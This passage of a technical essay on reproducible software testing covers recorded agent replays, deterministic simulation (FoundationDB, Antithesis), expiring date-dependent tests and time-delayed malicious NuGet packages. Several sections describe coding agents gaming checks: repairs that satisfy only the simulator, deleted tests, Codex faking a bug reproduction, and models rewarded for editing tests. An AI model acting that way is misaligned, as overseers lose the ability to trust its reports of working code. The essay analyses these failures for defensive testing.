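The success probability of 1 is based on the assumption that every replay succeeds unless the infrastructure fails. Even a slightly lower probability can make a failure likely over many replays. A task that runs every 30 minutes runs 1,440 times in a 30-day month. If the first run is correct and each replay has a 99.9% chance of succeeding, the chance of a month without a failure is 0.999^1439, or about 24%.

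The claimed 99% saving in tokens is also a calculation, but it is more convincing because the replays don't call a model. Based on the paper's table, an ordinary run uses 500 tokens and the recording uses 1,050, so the saving over *n* runs is 1 − 1,050/(500*n*). That gives 99.85% for a task that runs every 30 minutes for a month and 93% for a daily task. The replays were also faster, averaging 0.90 seconds on the weather task compared with 7.82 seconds for the agent.

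LOOP doesn't check whether the replies still make sense. If the weather service switched to Fahrenheit, the log would fill up with wrong temperatures and every run would appear to succeed. Wang and colleagues say that LOOP goes back to using a model whenever something fails, but their own list of failures has an exception. If a replayed step fails, LOOP logs the error and tries again at the next scheduled time, so a permanent change to the service could make the task fail indefinitely. They propose checking outputs and periodically making new recordings, but haven't built either.

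### Recordings, mocks, simulated services and live calls

A developer can also test a program with hand-written replies, called mocks, or with a small program that imitates the service:

| Source of replies | Repeatability | Realism | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | High, if calls match | Real replies, but only to the original questions | Becomes outdated when the service or the program's requests change |
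| Hand-written mock | High | Depends on what its author believes about the service | Becomes outdated, and may be wrong from the start |
| Simulated service | High, if its data and any random choices are reset | Can answer new questions and remember changes, within the rules its author wrote | Needs updating whenever the real service changes |
| Live call | Low | Includes current data, faults and delays | Stays current, but may not reproduce an old result |

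Mocks are especially risky when the same agent writes the program and the test. Suppose the currency service returns `{"rates": {"USD": 1.08}}`, but the agent assumes it returns `{"USD": 1.08}`. The agent will probably make the same mistake in the mock, so the test will pass and the program will fail on its first real request. A test that replays a recording of the service's actual response would expose the mistake immediately.

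A simulated service is the most useful of these for the corrected billing script. With a table of rates for March, it could answer the request for Tuesday, and developers could also make it return a rate of zero or fail to reply. But someone has to build it, and it will reproduce any misunderstanding its author has about the real service.

Recorded model responses become outdated when the instructions change. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* suggests recording one exchange with an expensive model, then testing up to 100 versions of an agent against it without paying again. These tests can show whether a new version still handles the old reply correctly, but not how the model would respond to a new prompt. Docker recommends deleting the recording and making a new one when the instructions change significantly.

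### When the real service changes

A passing replay doesn't show what the service does today. *Proof of Execution* (2026) explicitly describes replay fidelity as internal consistency and not a claim about the outside world.

Suppose the currency service renames the field `USD` to `usd_rate` in May. The saved reply still has the old name, so the tests keep passing, but the script fails the next time it prepares a real bill. If the service instead kept the name but began returning euros per dollar, the tests would still pass, but the script would multiply 100 euros by about 0.93 and bill the customer $93.

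A periodic live check can detect both changes. Once a day, for example, a separate program could send the recorded request to the real service and compare the new reply with the saved one. The rate for 30 March should still be 1.08, so the program can compare the values exactly. For a value that changes, such as today's rate, it can compare only the field names and types, and check that the number is within a plausible range. If this check is kept separate from the replay tests, an outage at the service doesn't stop developers from releasing an unrelated change.

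The service can still change an hour after the check, or change its reply to a request that the recording doesn't include. The program also can't repeat a real payment every day, so it would have to use the provider's test system, which may behave differently from the real one. Models need another approach because their wording can vary even when nothing is wrong. A team could run the agent live several times on cases with known answers and compare its decisions and tool calls with those answers.

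When a check finds a difference, someone should review the new reply before it replaces the old one. If the 0.93 came from a temporary fault at the service, an automatic update would save it as the expected answer, and the tests would pass with a bill of $93.

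## Deterministic simulation testing: FoundationDB, Antithesis and Tickloom

A recording holds only the replies and timing of a run that has already happened. A database spread over several machines might work for months and then lose a payment because one message arrived late while another machine was restarting. Deterministic simulation testing creates such situations before release. Developers run all the system's machines inside one program that also simulates the clock, network and disks. A seeded generator decides when each message arrives and what breaks.

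In the earlier notation, the seed determines the schedule *s* and most of the input *x*, so each run is deterministic, and different seeds explore different schedules. Developers specify properties that should hold under every schedule, for example that a read never returns an outdated value, and the simulator checks them. If a check fails, anyone with the same code can reproduce the failure by rerunning that seed.

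Joshi (2026), in *Deterministic Simulation Testing*, explains why ordinary tests miss so many of these bugs. If they simulate failures at all, they usually include only clean ones, such as the orderly shutdown of a database node. Real components often fail only partly. A disk may take 500 milliseconds to complete a write that normally takes 2, or a process may freeze for several seconds and then continue as before.

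### A late message and an old bill

Suppose a firm stores each customer's bill on two servers, A and B. A client corrects a bill from $100 to $110 by writing to A, which stores the new amount, sends a copy to B and confirms the write. The client then reads the bill from B. This program simulates both servers, the client and the network:

```python
import heapq, random

def run(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
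    stored = {"A": 100, "B": 100}
    queue, now, sent = [], 0, 0

    def send(message):
        nonlocal sent
        sent += 1
        delay = 1 + int(10 * rng.random())     # 1 to 10 ticks
        heapq.heappush(queue, (now + delay, sent, message))

    send("write to A")
    while queue:
        now, _, message = heapq.heappop(queue)
        if message == "write to A":
            stored["A"] = 110
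            send("copy to B")
            send("confirm to client")
        elif message == "copy to B":
            stored["B"] = 110
        elif message == "confirm to client":
            send("read from B")
        elif message == "read from B":
            assert stored["B"] == 110, f"seed {seed}, tick {now}: old bill"
```

Time passes in ticks, which are just numbers. The loop takes the message that is due next, moves the clock to its arrival time and runs the code of whichever machine receives it. Seeds 0 and 1 pass, and seed 2 fails:

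| Tick | Event with seed 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | The client sends the write to A, with a delay of 10 |
| 10 | A stores $110, then sends the copy (delay 10) and the confirmation (delay 1) |
| 11 | The client gets the confirmation and sends its read to B (delay 1) |
| 12 | B still has $100, and the check fails with "seed 2, tick 12: old bill" |
| 20 | The copy would have reached B |

A could fix this by waiting for B to acknowledge the copy before confirming the write. But then no write could finish while B was down, so many databases use a quorum, a minimum number of replicas that must respond. With three replicas, a write might wait for any two, and a read might query any two and return the newer value. Any two pairs share at least one replica, so the read will include the confirmed write. Joshi uses a quorum store as his running example.

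Seed 0 passes only because of how the simulator breaks ties. The copy and the read both reach B at tick 17, and the loop handles the copy first because A sent it first. A real server might handle them in the other order, so a better simulator would also use the seed to break ties.

### The loop in Tickloom

Joshi's guide to *Tickloom*, his Java framework, describes a similar loop for larger systems. Each call to `tick()` advances the clock by one and does the work in a fixed order: the network delivers messages that are due, a message bus passes them to the right processes, the processes run, and storage commits pending writes. Everything runs in one thread, so the number of possible interleavings no longer matters within a run.

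Timeouts also count ticks. If a process starts waiting at tick 100 with a timeout of 5 ticks, it gives up at tick 105, however fast the computer is. A test can simulate an hour's wait by calling `tick()` in a loop. In production, Tickloom replaces the simulated network with a real one but keeps the same loop, so a timeout's length in seconds depends on how fast the loop runs.

Tickloom checks its own repeatability by running a seed twice and comparing the histories, which list each client's requests and replies. In condensed form:

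```java
var first  = new QuorumSimulationRunner(42L).runAndGetHistory(5_000);
var second = new QuorumSimulationRunner(42L).runAndGetHistory(5_000);
assert first.equals(second);
```

It then passes a history to a checker from Jepsen, a widely used set of tools for testing databases. The developer must choose which property to check. *Linearizability* requires each operation to appear to take effect at one moment between its request and its reply, so a read that starts after a write has finished must return the new value. *Sequential consistency* only requires that the operations fit into some single order that keeps each client's own operations in sequence. The history from seed 2 violates both. If a second client had read the old bill at tick 12, the history would violate linearizability but satisfy sequential consistency, because that client's read could be placed before the write. A developer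 who checked only sequential consistency would then miss the outdated bill.

### How many seeds are enough

In the example, the bug appears when the copy takes longer than the confirmation and the read combined. Of the 1,000 equally likely combinations of those three delays, 120 meet this condition, so a random seed exposes the bug with probability *p* = 0.12. The chance that *n* independent seeds all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives

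*P*(found) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding the bug, *n* has to be about 3/*p* when *p* is small:

| *p* | Seeds for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million |

The value of *p* depends on the simulated network as well as on the bug. If the network delivered nearly every message in one tick and took ten ticks for only one message in 1,000, *p* would fall to about 0.001, and the developers would need about 3,000 seeds instead of 24 to find the same bug. This is why simulators make late messages and disk failures far more common than they are in practice.

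Developers don't know *p* in advance. As with Dhage's agent runs, 3,000 seeds without a failure suggest only that *p* is below about 0.001 for these requests and simulated faults. If the simulator can't produce the conditions that cause the failure, *p* is zero and running more seeds won't help.

Seeds also become unreliable as regression tests when the code changes. Making A wait for B's acknowledgement adds a message, which shifts every later delay under seed 2, so the seed might pass even if the repair is wrong. Running a few thousand new seeds is a much better test of the repair.

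### Simulation built into FoundationDB

FoundationDB, an open-source key-value database, is the best-known example of deterministic simulation testing. Its developers wrote the simulator before the database. According to FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing*, the developers run tens of thousands of simulations every night, each simulating a whole cluster in one thread. Simulated time usually passes about ten times as fast as real time.

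One test arranges the database's keys in a ring, and simulated clients run transactions that rearrange the ring but should never break it. If two transactions interfere with each other, the ring breaks, which is easy to check. Meanwhile, the simulator restarts machines, fills up disks and delays messages. The developers once competed to design the failure that exposed the most difficult bugs, and the winner was "swizzle-clogging". It stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one, then restores them one by one in a different random order.

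FoundationDB's simulator also produces the untidy failures that Joshi describes. *testing distributed systems w deterministic simulation 2014*, a set of notes on a talk by Will Wilson, reproduces code in which a broken connection may close at both ends or at only one, so the two machines can disagree about whether they are still connected. A feature called Buggify lets developers mark places in the database's own code where it should sometimes behave unusually during a simulation.

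The blog post *Correct and robust, choose both* gives the command for repeating a failure of the ring test:

```
./fdbserver -r simulation -f ./SwizzledCycleTest.toml -b on -s 1094093328
```

The last number is the seed. It controls the errors, the delays and even the order in which parts of the program run.

FoundationDB's developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of about one trillion CPU-hours of simulation. The estimate includes extra credit for the severity of the simulated failures, so it shouldn't be taken literally. Even 50,000 runs a night for ten years would total about 180 million, and each run would have to count for more than 5,000 hours to reach one trillion.

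### Coding rules and their cost

A program has to follow certain rules to run inside a simulator like this. *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust*, from the data-streaming company S2, lists four: run in a single thread, give every random number generator a known seed, never read a physical clock, and never contact anything outside the simulation. The billing script from the first section breaks all four.

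Existing programs may need a lot of work before they can run in a deterministic simulation. Red Planet Labs' *How Rama is tested* (2023) reports that the company had to refactor its data platform, Rama, to simulate it. Its engineers consider the method "overwhelmingly better for most tests", partly because they can add logging without making a bug disappear. They still need other tests for real concurrency, which the simulation removes.

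A single stray clock reading can break repeatability, so the blog post *deterministic simulation testing* recommends running every seed twice and comparing the traces. According to the notes on Wilson's talk, FoundationDB did this for about 1% of its simulations.

A developer can avoid most of the refactoring by replacing standard libraries. Li's *Deterministic Simulation Testing for Distributed Systems* describes Diorama, an academic tool that gives Java programs an in-memory network and a logical clock. The program stays almost unchanged, but it must use Java's ordinary network sockets directly, so Diorama can't test the many Java servers that use a networking library such as Netty.

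### Unmodified software under Antithesis

Antithesis, whose chief executive is the same Will Wilson, puts the simulation beneath the operating system, in a hypervisor (a program that runs virtual machines). Pshenichkin explains in *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?* that Antithesis runs all of a customer's servers and clients as containers inside one virtual machine and makes that machine deterministic. The customer's code can read the clock and start threads as usual, but the clock returns a virtual time that depends only on what the machine has executed so far.

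rr and DetTrace also control a program from below, but they do it for Linux processes rather than for a complete computer. Like rr, the hypervisor has to cope with inexact instruction counts and late interrupts. The counter that its engineers wanted to use for virtual time was wrong about once in a trillion instructions. At three billion instructions a second, that is an error roughly every five and a half minutes, and any one of them could make two runs diverge. To find the causes of divergence, the engineers collected about 50 GiB of logs from each 20-minute run.

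Brink (2026), an organisation that supports Bitcoin developers, provides some independent evidence that this is hard but possible. It describes building a deterministic hypervisor for its own testing tool, and its account likewise concentrates on simulating time and stopping at an exact instruction.

Each virtual machine uses a single processor core, so its threads take turns. Antithesis controls the guest system's scheduling and can deliberately starve a thread to expose a race condition. To test faster, it runs a separate virtual machine on each core, up to 96 on a large processor. It can also return to an earlier point in a run and continue from there with a new seed, so it can try a different second hour without repeating the first.

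The two approaches compare as follows:

| | Simulation inside the program | Deterministic hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | Clocks, random numbers, messages and storage must go through replaceable parts | None needed for determinism |
| Main cost | Refactoring, and following the rules in all later code | Years of specialist engineering, or paying a company that has done it |
| Scope of the checks | The internal state of every simulated machine | Mainly the system's behaviour from outside |
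| Likely blind spots | Real threads, and any library left out of the simulation | Bugs that need two cores to run at the same instant |

TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) argues that a major advantage of building the simulator into the system is being able to check internal state. One check in TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, fails if a server enters a certain recovery state when the simulator hasn't injected a fault. From outside, that server might just look slow. Developers can put similar checks in a program that runs under a hypervisor, but the program wouldn't normally have access to a record of the faults the hypervisor had injected.

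### Bugs outside the simulation

Both approaches rely on a model of the network and the disks. *Testing Distributed Systems with Deterministic Simulation by Will Wilson [Talk]* (2018), another set of notes on the FoundationDB talk, lists two ways the model can be wrong. The faults it simulates may not be severe enough, or its developers may have misunderstood what the operating system and hardware guarantee. For example, a simulator might treat a write as safe once the disk reports it complete, although a real disk could still lose it in a power cut.

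Faults may also be related. In the notes' example, moisture destroys one disk and shortens the life of others in the same rack. A simulator that made disks fail independently would almost never destroy three at once, so it would make the *p* of a bug that needs all three to fail far too low. FoundationDB accounted for related failures, and its developers also tested it on real hardware, in a setup called Sinkhole.

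Someone also has to write the requests that simulated clients send. *What's the big deal about Deterministic Simulation Testing?* (2024) notes that this applies even to customers of Antithesis. In the billing example, a client that always read from A would never expose the bug, whatever the seed.

The best evidence of such gaps comes from TigerBeetle, whose team has unusual expertise in this method. The company hired Kyle Kingsbury, the creator of Jepsen, to test its database. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) reports that most of his findings were in the less tested parts of the system, as the company expected. But he also found a correctness bug in the query engine, which had been through a great many randomised tests and appeared to be well covered.

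In *Why Antithesis?*, Wayne (2026) compares simulation with formal methods, which use mathematics to check a system or a model of it. He disputes the common view that simulation is just a less advanced method. A formal check can cover every schedule of a small model, whereas a simulation runs the real code on a sample of schedules. Wayne works for Antithesis, so he has a stake in the comparison, but the distinction is sound.

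### Evidence on AI-written software

Simulation seems well suited to coding agents in that they can run thousands of seeds without a person's help and repeat any failure they find. A hypervisor is probably the easier choice for agent-written code, because the agent doesn't have to follow the four rules.

The Information's *Why AI-Written Software Needs a Flight Simulator* reported in October 2026 that corporate officers see rising demand for software to stress-test AI-written applications by simulating network problems and other disasters, including cyberattacks by rogue AIs. The demand suggests that companies are worried about the code, but it isn't evidence that the tests work.

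Antithesis (2026) announced in April that coding agents can use its platform to correct their own code without human intervention. It argues that agents need a check they can't tamper with, because they sometimes cheat by deleting tests. Jane Street, a trading firm that uses Antithesis, led the company's recent $105 million funding round. This is a sign of one customer's confidence, but Jane Street isn't an independent judge now that it is an investor.

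The published numbers also come from the company. Antithesis' *Verifying that AI-developed software actually works* (2026) advertises these results:

| Customer | Claim |
|---|---|
| MongoDB | More than 75 severe bugs that all other testing missed |
| Confluent | Changes verified 40 times faster |
| Turso | Releases ready 10 times faster, with fewer critical failures |

None of these figures separates agent-written code from human-written code. Finding 75 bugs is impressive, but the count doesn't show how many remain, or how many the customer would have found by spending the same money on other tests. A fairer experiment would give several agents the same tasks, with and without access to a simulator, and then test all the resulting code with faults that none of the agents had seen.

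The same advertisement says that language models write tests that are "far too simple (and often useless)". Li is more optimistic and reports that two of Diorama's three example test suites, those for JRaft and ScaleCube, were written entirely by AI agents. He attributes this to the tests being ordinary Java. But generating a test suite is easier than generating one that finds bugs, and these examples don't establish how good the tests are.

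Joshi claims only that he finds it relatively easy to build example code with language models, because Tickloom's parts have stable names that he can use in a prompt. In his example, he asks a model to refer to an existing Tickloom test and write new ones in which servers' clocks disagree. In these tests, a minority of the servers overwrites newer data after a network failure, and Jepsen's checker should show that the history isn't linearizable. The prompt already specifies the fault, the expected damage and the property to check, so a person has done much of the difficult work. Joshi says that everyone is still experimenting.

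The method can also test the ordinary program around a model. *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST* (Wickström, 2025) describes a test rig for Amp, a coding agent. Users had reported corrupted conversations, errors from invalid tool calls and sessions that seemed to run forever, which were usually impractical or impossible to reproduce by hand. The rig runs randomised tests on Amp's central component to reproduce these problems deterministically.

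### A repair that passes every seed

An agent that can see the checks may write code that satisfies only those checks. An agent given the billing simulator and told to make seed 2 pass could make A wait nine ticks before confirming the write. In the simulator, the copy takes at most ten ticks, and the confirmation and the read together take at least two, so the copy now always arrives before the read. All seeds pass, including those the agent never tried. On a real network, a copy that takes longer than expected would still leave the client with the old bill.

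Keeping some fault settings secret would expose this repair. If delays could range from 1 to 50 ticks, about one seed in twelve would fail. Keeping only some seeds secret wouldn't expose it, because they would all use the same simulated network.

The agent could also stop A from confirming writes at all. The client would then never send its read, so the check would never fail. To rule this out, developers need a *liveness* property, which requires that something useful eventually happens, as well as a *safety* property, which requires that nothing bad happens. Here the liveness property might be that A confirms every write within 100 ticks once all faults have ended.

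An agent that controls the test environment has even more freedom. The essay *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a convincing video in which OpenAI's Codex appeared to reproduce a bug. The author then tried to reproduce it by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. A seed from such an environment would reproduce the same result every time. Developers should therefore keep the simulator, its fault settings and the final checks where the agent can't edit them, and run the seeds themselves before accepting a repair.

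## Code that depends on the date: expiring tests and delayed payloads

Developers often fix the clock to make runs repeatable, because a changing date can break a replay or make two simulated runs differ. But a fixed clock also hides any code that runs only on other dates. Suppose a contract sets a late fee of 2% until the end of 2026 and 3% after that, and an agent writes this function:

```python
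def late_fee(amount, days_late):
    if days_late <= 0:
        return 0
    if date.today() < date(2027, 1, 1):
        return amount * 0.02
    return amount * 0.30
```

The agent typed 0.30 instead of 0.03 in the last line. With the clock fixed at 31 March 2026, the code charges the correct $2 fee on an overdue $100 invoice in each of a thousand runs. From 1 January 2027, it would charge customers $30 instead of $3.

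More runs don't help because the date, which is part of the input *x*, is the same in all of them. Trying other amounts doesn't help either. A coverage report, which lists the lines that a test executed, would show that the last line never ran, and a reviewer who read the function would probably notice the mistake.

### Tests that expire

Conversely, a program can stay correct while one of its tests starts failing because a date has passed. Developers call these tests time bombs, although they are usually accidental.

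Several examples come from Django, a web framework, and Astropy, an astronomy library. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, includes tasks from both. One Django test creates a cookie that expires on 1 January 2028 and checks that the date comes back unchanged. Wiedemann (2019), in *Fix tests in 2028*, postponed the problem by moving the date to 2038. He went no further because later dates cause failures on 32-bit systems.

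The same test had already been unreliable in another way. Charette reported in *Transient failure of requests.tests.RequestsTests.test_far_expiration* that the cookie's date was sometimes one second late, probably because the code read the clock twice and the clock moved to the next second between the two readings.

In another Django example, a function's correct answer changes with the year. Some web dates give the year in only two digits, and the HTTP standard requires software to treat such a date as past if it appears to be more than 50 years ahead. Jensen reported in *django.utils.http.parse_http_date two digit year check is incorrect* that Django wrongly used a fixed cut-off instead. The corrected code compares the date with the current year. In 2019 it would read "70" as 1970, because 2070 was 51 years away, but from 1 January 2020 it would read "70" as 2070. A test that always expected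 1970 would then have failed even though the code was right.

Reviewers asked for a fixed year in the tests, and the final version replaces the clock with one set to a particular year. This is a good use of a fixed clock, because the test can still try two-digit years on both sides of the cut-off.

Astropy's tests can fail because a data file gets old. The library uses a table of leap seconds, the extra seconds occasionally added to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation, and each edition of the table has an expiry date. The test code in *test update leap seconds* sets a threshold 150 days after the current date, so a table's expiry date can end up earlier than the threshold without anyone changing the code. Wilson reported in *autopkgtest test_system_file_used_if_not_expired failing in impish* that an Astropy test was failing in Ubuntu, apparently because of this threshold, which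 an earlier patch had already relaxed.

Pinning every package doesn't prevent these failures. Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, uses Guix for its builds, which keeps the recipe for each dependency fixed. One dependency, osslsigncode, has a test certificate that expired on 1 January 2026. Six days later, psgreco (2026) reported in *Guix builds fail after 2026* that a clean build failed unless the clock was set to 2025 while preparing the build environment. Contributors considered newer certificates and a newer version of the package, which would have added dependencies. The patch psgreco posted turned off the package's tests instead, so the build can finish but the tests can no longer catch other problems.

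In Debian's *MBF* (2024), short for mass bug filing, Santiago Vila describes trying to find such failures in advance by building Debian's packages with the clock set to 10 June 2028, the estimated end of support for the next release. About 50 packages had time bombs. Some failures were misleading, because a package that contacted the internet during its build could fail when a website's current certificate appeared to have expired. Debian's *Building packages in the future* (2025) reports that a second round of builds found 11 more packages with time bombs, plus one whose earlier fix had been lost.

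Moving a date forward is the easiest repair, and it can be good enough if nobody will use that version for long. curl's *Allow tests to pass by 2037-02-12* also moves a date forward. Making the test independent of the date is better. GitLab's developers did this in *Backport of 'Fix broken master by making tests date-independent'* after date-dependent tests broke their pipeline. For certificates, Vila suggests generating a new one during each build.

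### Effects on an agent's score

SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to this problem because it consists of old code. According to Epoch AI, it has 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects. The agent gets a project as it was before the fix and a description of the bug. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the original fix. If one of those tests has expired, the agent fails even if its repair is correct.

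Suppose an agent solves 400 of the 500 tasks in December and scores 80%. If the tests for ten of the solved tasks expire on 1 January, the same repairs then score 78%. Someone comparing that score with a newer agent's December score might conclude that the newer agent was better.

It isn't clear whether a passed date has already changed a published SWE-bench score, but other faults in the tests have had the same effect:

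- *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found three Astropy tasks that all eight agents failed for the same reason. In one, every test passed but the benchmark still marked the task as unresolved. In the other two, the tests failed during setup or collection. The benchmark's maintainers confirmed all three faults.
- *Arctic-SWE* (2026) left 17 tasks out of its scores. Nine had tests that needed the network, which the experiment blocked, and in two others even the reference repair failed its own tests. One of those two was an Astropy task that *Beyond Final Code* had also reported.
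- *SWE-Cycle* (2026) compared test scripts with a separate judge and traced nearly a third of their disagreements to failures in the evaluation software. In about 178 cases, a missing or corrupted file stopped the test framework before it reached the agent's code. The paper expects such failures to become more common as software versions change.

Researchers sometimes assume that any repair that fails its tests is wrong. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) counted every repair that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would reject. METR considers this fairly reasonable because people had screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid repairs. But a test can pass that screening and expire a few years later.

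The same fault can affect training, where a model may get a reward for each attempt that passes the tests. If a test has expired, every honest attempt gets no reward. A training method that compares several attempts at one task then has no difference to learn from, so the main effect is wasted computing time. It would be worse if one attempt passed by editing the test or changing the clock, because the reward would train the model to tamper with tests.

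Developers can detect most expired tests by running them against the reference repair just before each evaluation or training run. If the repair fails, they can leave the task out or set the clock to the date of the original fix. Setting the clock keeps old and new scores comparable because every agent faces the same tasks.

### Flaky tests written by models

An expired test passes on every run before a certain date and fails on every run after it, so it isn't flaky in the usual sense. Studies that repeat a test many times in quick succession will therefore rarely find one.

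Flaky tests were a problem long before models wrote them. Charette's cookie failure dates from more than a decade ago, and Google has reported that flaky failures break 3.5% of the runs in its testing pipeline. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) cite Google's figure and examine whether models add to the problem. They gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large the test files of four databases (SAP HANA, MySQL, SQLite and DuckDB), asked for extra tests, and ran each test 30 times.

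They found 115 flaky tests and identified the causes by hand:

| Cause | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on an order that the database doesn't guarantee | 72 | 63% |
| Leftover changes from an earlier run of the test | 12 | 10% |
| Concurrency | 9 | 8% |
| File operations | 5 | 4% |
| Unseeded random values | 4 | 3% |
| Time | 2 | 2% |
| Uninitialised variables | 2 | 2% |
| Other or unknown | 9 | 8% |

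All 72 tests in the first row were for DuckDB. In a typical one, the model wrote a query without `ORDER BY` but expected the rows in a particular order. This is the same mistake as relying on the order of `os.listdir`.

The 2% for time covers precision problems, such as a result that is one second late, so it is almost no evidence of how common expiring tests are. The study also can't measure the share caused by test order, because each C++ test ran in its own container and the SQL tests always ran in file order. A test that depended on another would usually behave the same way every time. With 30 runs, the researchers could expect to catch 99% of the tests that fail 15% of the time, but would miss many that fail less often.

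Flaky tests were rare overall. The highest rate was in Mistral's tests for MySQL, where 4 of 560 passing tests were flaky (0.71%), compared with 13 of 2,127 existing MySQL tests (0.61%). GPT-4o's rate for MySQL was lower than the existing tests' rate. For SQLite and DuckDB, the researchers found no flaky tests among more than 600,000 existing ones, but found 99 among those the models generated. Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

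In a second experiment, Berndt and colleagues added a check that failed half the time to the existing C++ tests, then asked the models for more tests. GPT-4o copied the check into 69% of its new tests for HANA and 42% of those for MySQL. The figures for Mistral were 78% and 58%. An agent extending a test file full of fixed expiry dates might well copy the dates too, so it makes sense to repair the old tests first.

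### The NuGet packages with delayed payloads

The same kind of date check can also be deliberate. On 5 November 2025, the security company Socket reported nine malicious packages to NuGet, the main package collection for Microsoft's .NET platform. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) explains that an account called shanhai666 published these nine packages and three harmless ones in 2023 and 2024. The malicious packages had 9,488 downloads. Socket published its findings on 6 November, while the packages were still available there. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that they have since been removed.

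Most of the packages helped programs use databases, and did so correctly. One version for SQL Server had a trigger date of 8 August 2027. Another SQL Server version and those for PostgreSQL and SQLite had one of 29 November 2028. After a package's trigger date, each database query had about a one in five chance of shutting down the whole program.

Sharp7Extend, which targeted users of a library for controlling industrial equipment, could crash the program immediately and would continue to do so until 6 June 2028. A second mechanism waited 30 to 90 minutes after the program started, then made about 80% of certain commands to the equipment fail without reporting an error.

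Someone could have tested one of the database packages any number of times in 2025 and found nothing wrong. A lockfile wouldn't have helped, because it would have ensured that every machine installed the same malicious file. Sharp7Extend was easier to catch because each operation had a one in five chance of causing a crash, so a test with ten operations would crash about 89% of the time. But a short test would end before the commands began to fail, and a test with a frozen clock would never reach that point.

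A reviewer who read the packages' code could have found the mechanism. A database helper has little reason to compare today's date with a fixed date years ahead, draw a random number and then shut down the program using it. But Pandya says the harmful part was only about 20 lines among thousands. The packages also contained compiled code, so a reviewer would have needed to decompile it or use a scanner. Someone who read only the firm's own code would have seen an ordinary package name. Other warning signs included different author names on packages from the same account.

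Pandya's claim that the delay and the random crashes make the cause nearly impossible to trace seems overstated. Pandya estimates that an online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash after about three seconds, and crashes that soon after every restart would get attention. A firm with a lockfile in version control could also find out who added the package and when. Still, the crashes would start years after the installation, and the person who chose the package might have left.

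Pandya doesn't report that any coding agent installed these packages. But an agent that chose packages because they had the right features and passed the tests would have had little reason to reject these.

### Passing the date in

For code that a developer controls, the best defence is to make the date a declared input. In the late-fee function, this means adding a `today` argument and using it in place of `date.today()`. A test can then try both sides of the change:

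```python
assert late_fee(100, 5, date(2026, 12, 31)) == 2
assert late_fee(100, 5, date(2027, 1, 1)) == 3
```

The second line fails immediately because the function returns 30. The developer doesn't have to wait for January or change the computer's clock.

A program can get the time from a replaceable component instead of the operating system, so that a test can set the time or move it forward. *Model-Based Testing of Object-Oriented Systems* (2014) already describes this technique for an online auction that takes about an hour but has to run in milliseconds during a test. In Java, developers can pass a `Clock` object to the part of the program that needs the time. However, *Testability Refactoring in Pull Requests* (2023) lists overriding the system time among the rarer changes developers make to code so they can test it.

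A date argument doesn't affect packages that read the clock themselves. Somebody also has to choose the right test dates, which are easy to find here because the function contains the date the fee changes.

### Searching for clock readings

A quick search of the code for calls such as `date.today()`, `datetime.now()` and `time.time()` would find the line in the late-fee function. A reviewer can also search the source of installed packages, where it is available.

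Most clock reads will be harmless, since programs use them to write logs, measure delays and check certificates. Even a branch that depends on the date can be correct, as in Django's fix for two-digit years. A comparison with a fixed future date deserves more attention, especially if one branch deletes data, sends something or stops the program.

A search for the usual function names can also miss code that gets the time from a file's timestamp, a database or a web server's reply. Pandya recommends scanning dependencies for time-based triggers and calls that terminate a process, which would catch more than a search of the firm's own code. But if a search finds nothing in a compiled package, that is only weak evidence that the package has no such code.

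### Running the code on other dates

When the code can't take a date as an argument, a developer can change the date that the whole program sees. One tool for this on Linux is libfaketime. As Debian's *faketime* explains, it loads a small library into the program, which intercepts the usual requests for the time. This runs the same tests on three dates:

```
for day in 2026-12-31 2027-01-01 2038-01-20; do
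    faketime "$day" python test_fees.py
done
```

By default the clock keeps running from the chosen date, so the tool doesn't make the program deterministic.

According to libfaketime's documentation, many Go programs and some Java systems bypass it, and a program can be designed to stop it from working. *Themis* (2026) notes that libfaketime changes the times a program reads but not the timestamps that the operating system writes to disk. Hofstaedtler (2025), in *Building packages in the future*, warned Debian's developers that such tools are very brittle and advised against relying on them for anything new.

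Hofstaedtler suggested using Linux's time namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of certain clocks, but another Debian developer replied that these namespaces can't change the date. Setting the clock of a temporary virtual machine is more reliable, because every program on it then gets the new date. Vila, who used this method, also had to turn off clock synchronization and configure the package installer to accept expired package lists. Bastian (2025) pointed out in *Building packages in the future* that someone has to restore the real date before the machine can make secure network connections again.

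Projects differ in how far ahead they set the clock for test builds. Reproducible Builds (2025) ran a test build in January 2025 with the clock set to March 2026. openSUSE, another Linux distribution, usually tests 16 years ahead, because its developer expects people to use some software for that long. In one such test, a database server failed because it didn't support dates after 2038.

A single future date isn't always enough, as the NuGet packages illustrate. The table applies their trigger dates to the day Socket published its report, Debian's test date and openSUSE's:

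| Simulated date | First SQL Server version | Other database versions | Sharp7Extend's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2025 | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| 10 June 2028 | Active | Inactive | Stopped |
| 20 January 2038 | Active | Active | Stopped |

Testing on the first and last dates would cover all three columns, but the test also has to make enough queries. If each query has a one in five chance of causing a crash, the test needs 14 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash.

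Developers need to test more dates to catch other conditions. A mistake that affects only 29 February won't appear in a test on 20 January 2038. Developers could run the code with the clock set to each day of the next ten years, which would take about an hour at one second per run. That would still miss code that runs only at an hour they didn't test.

### Keeping the clock fixed in production

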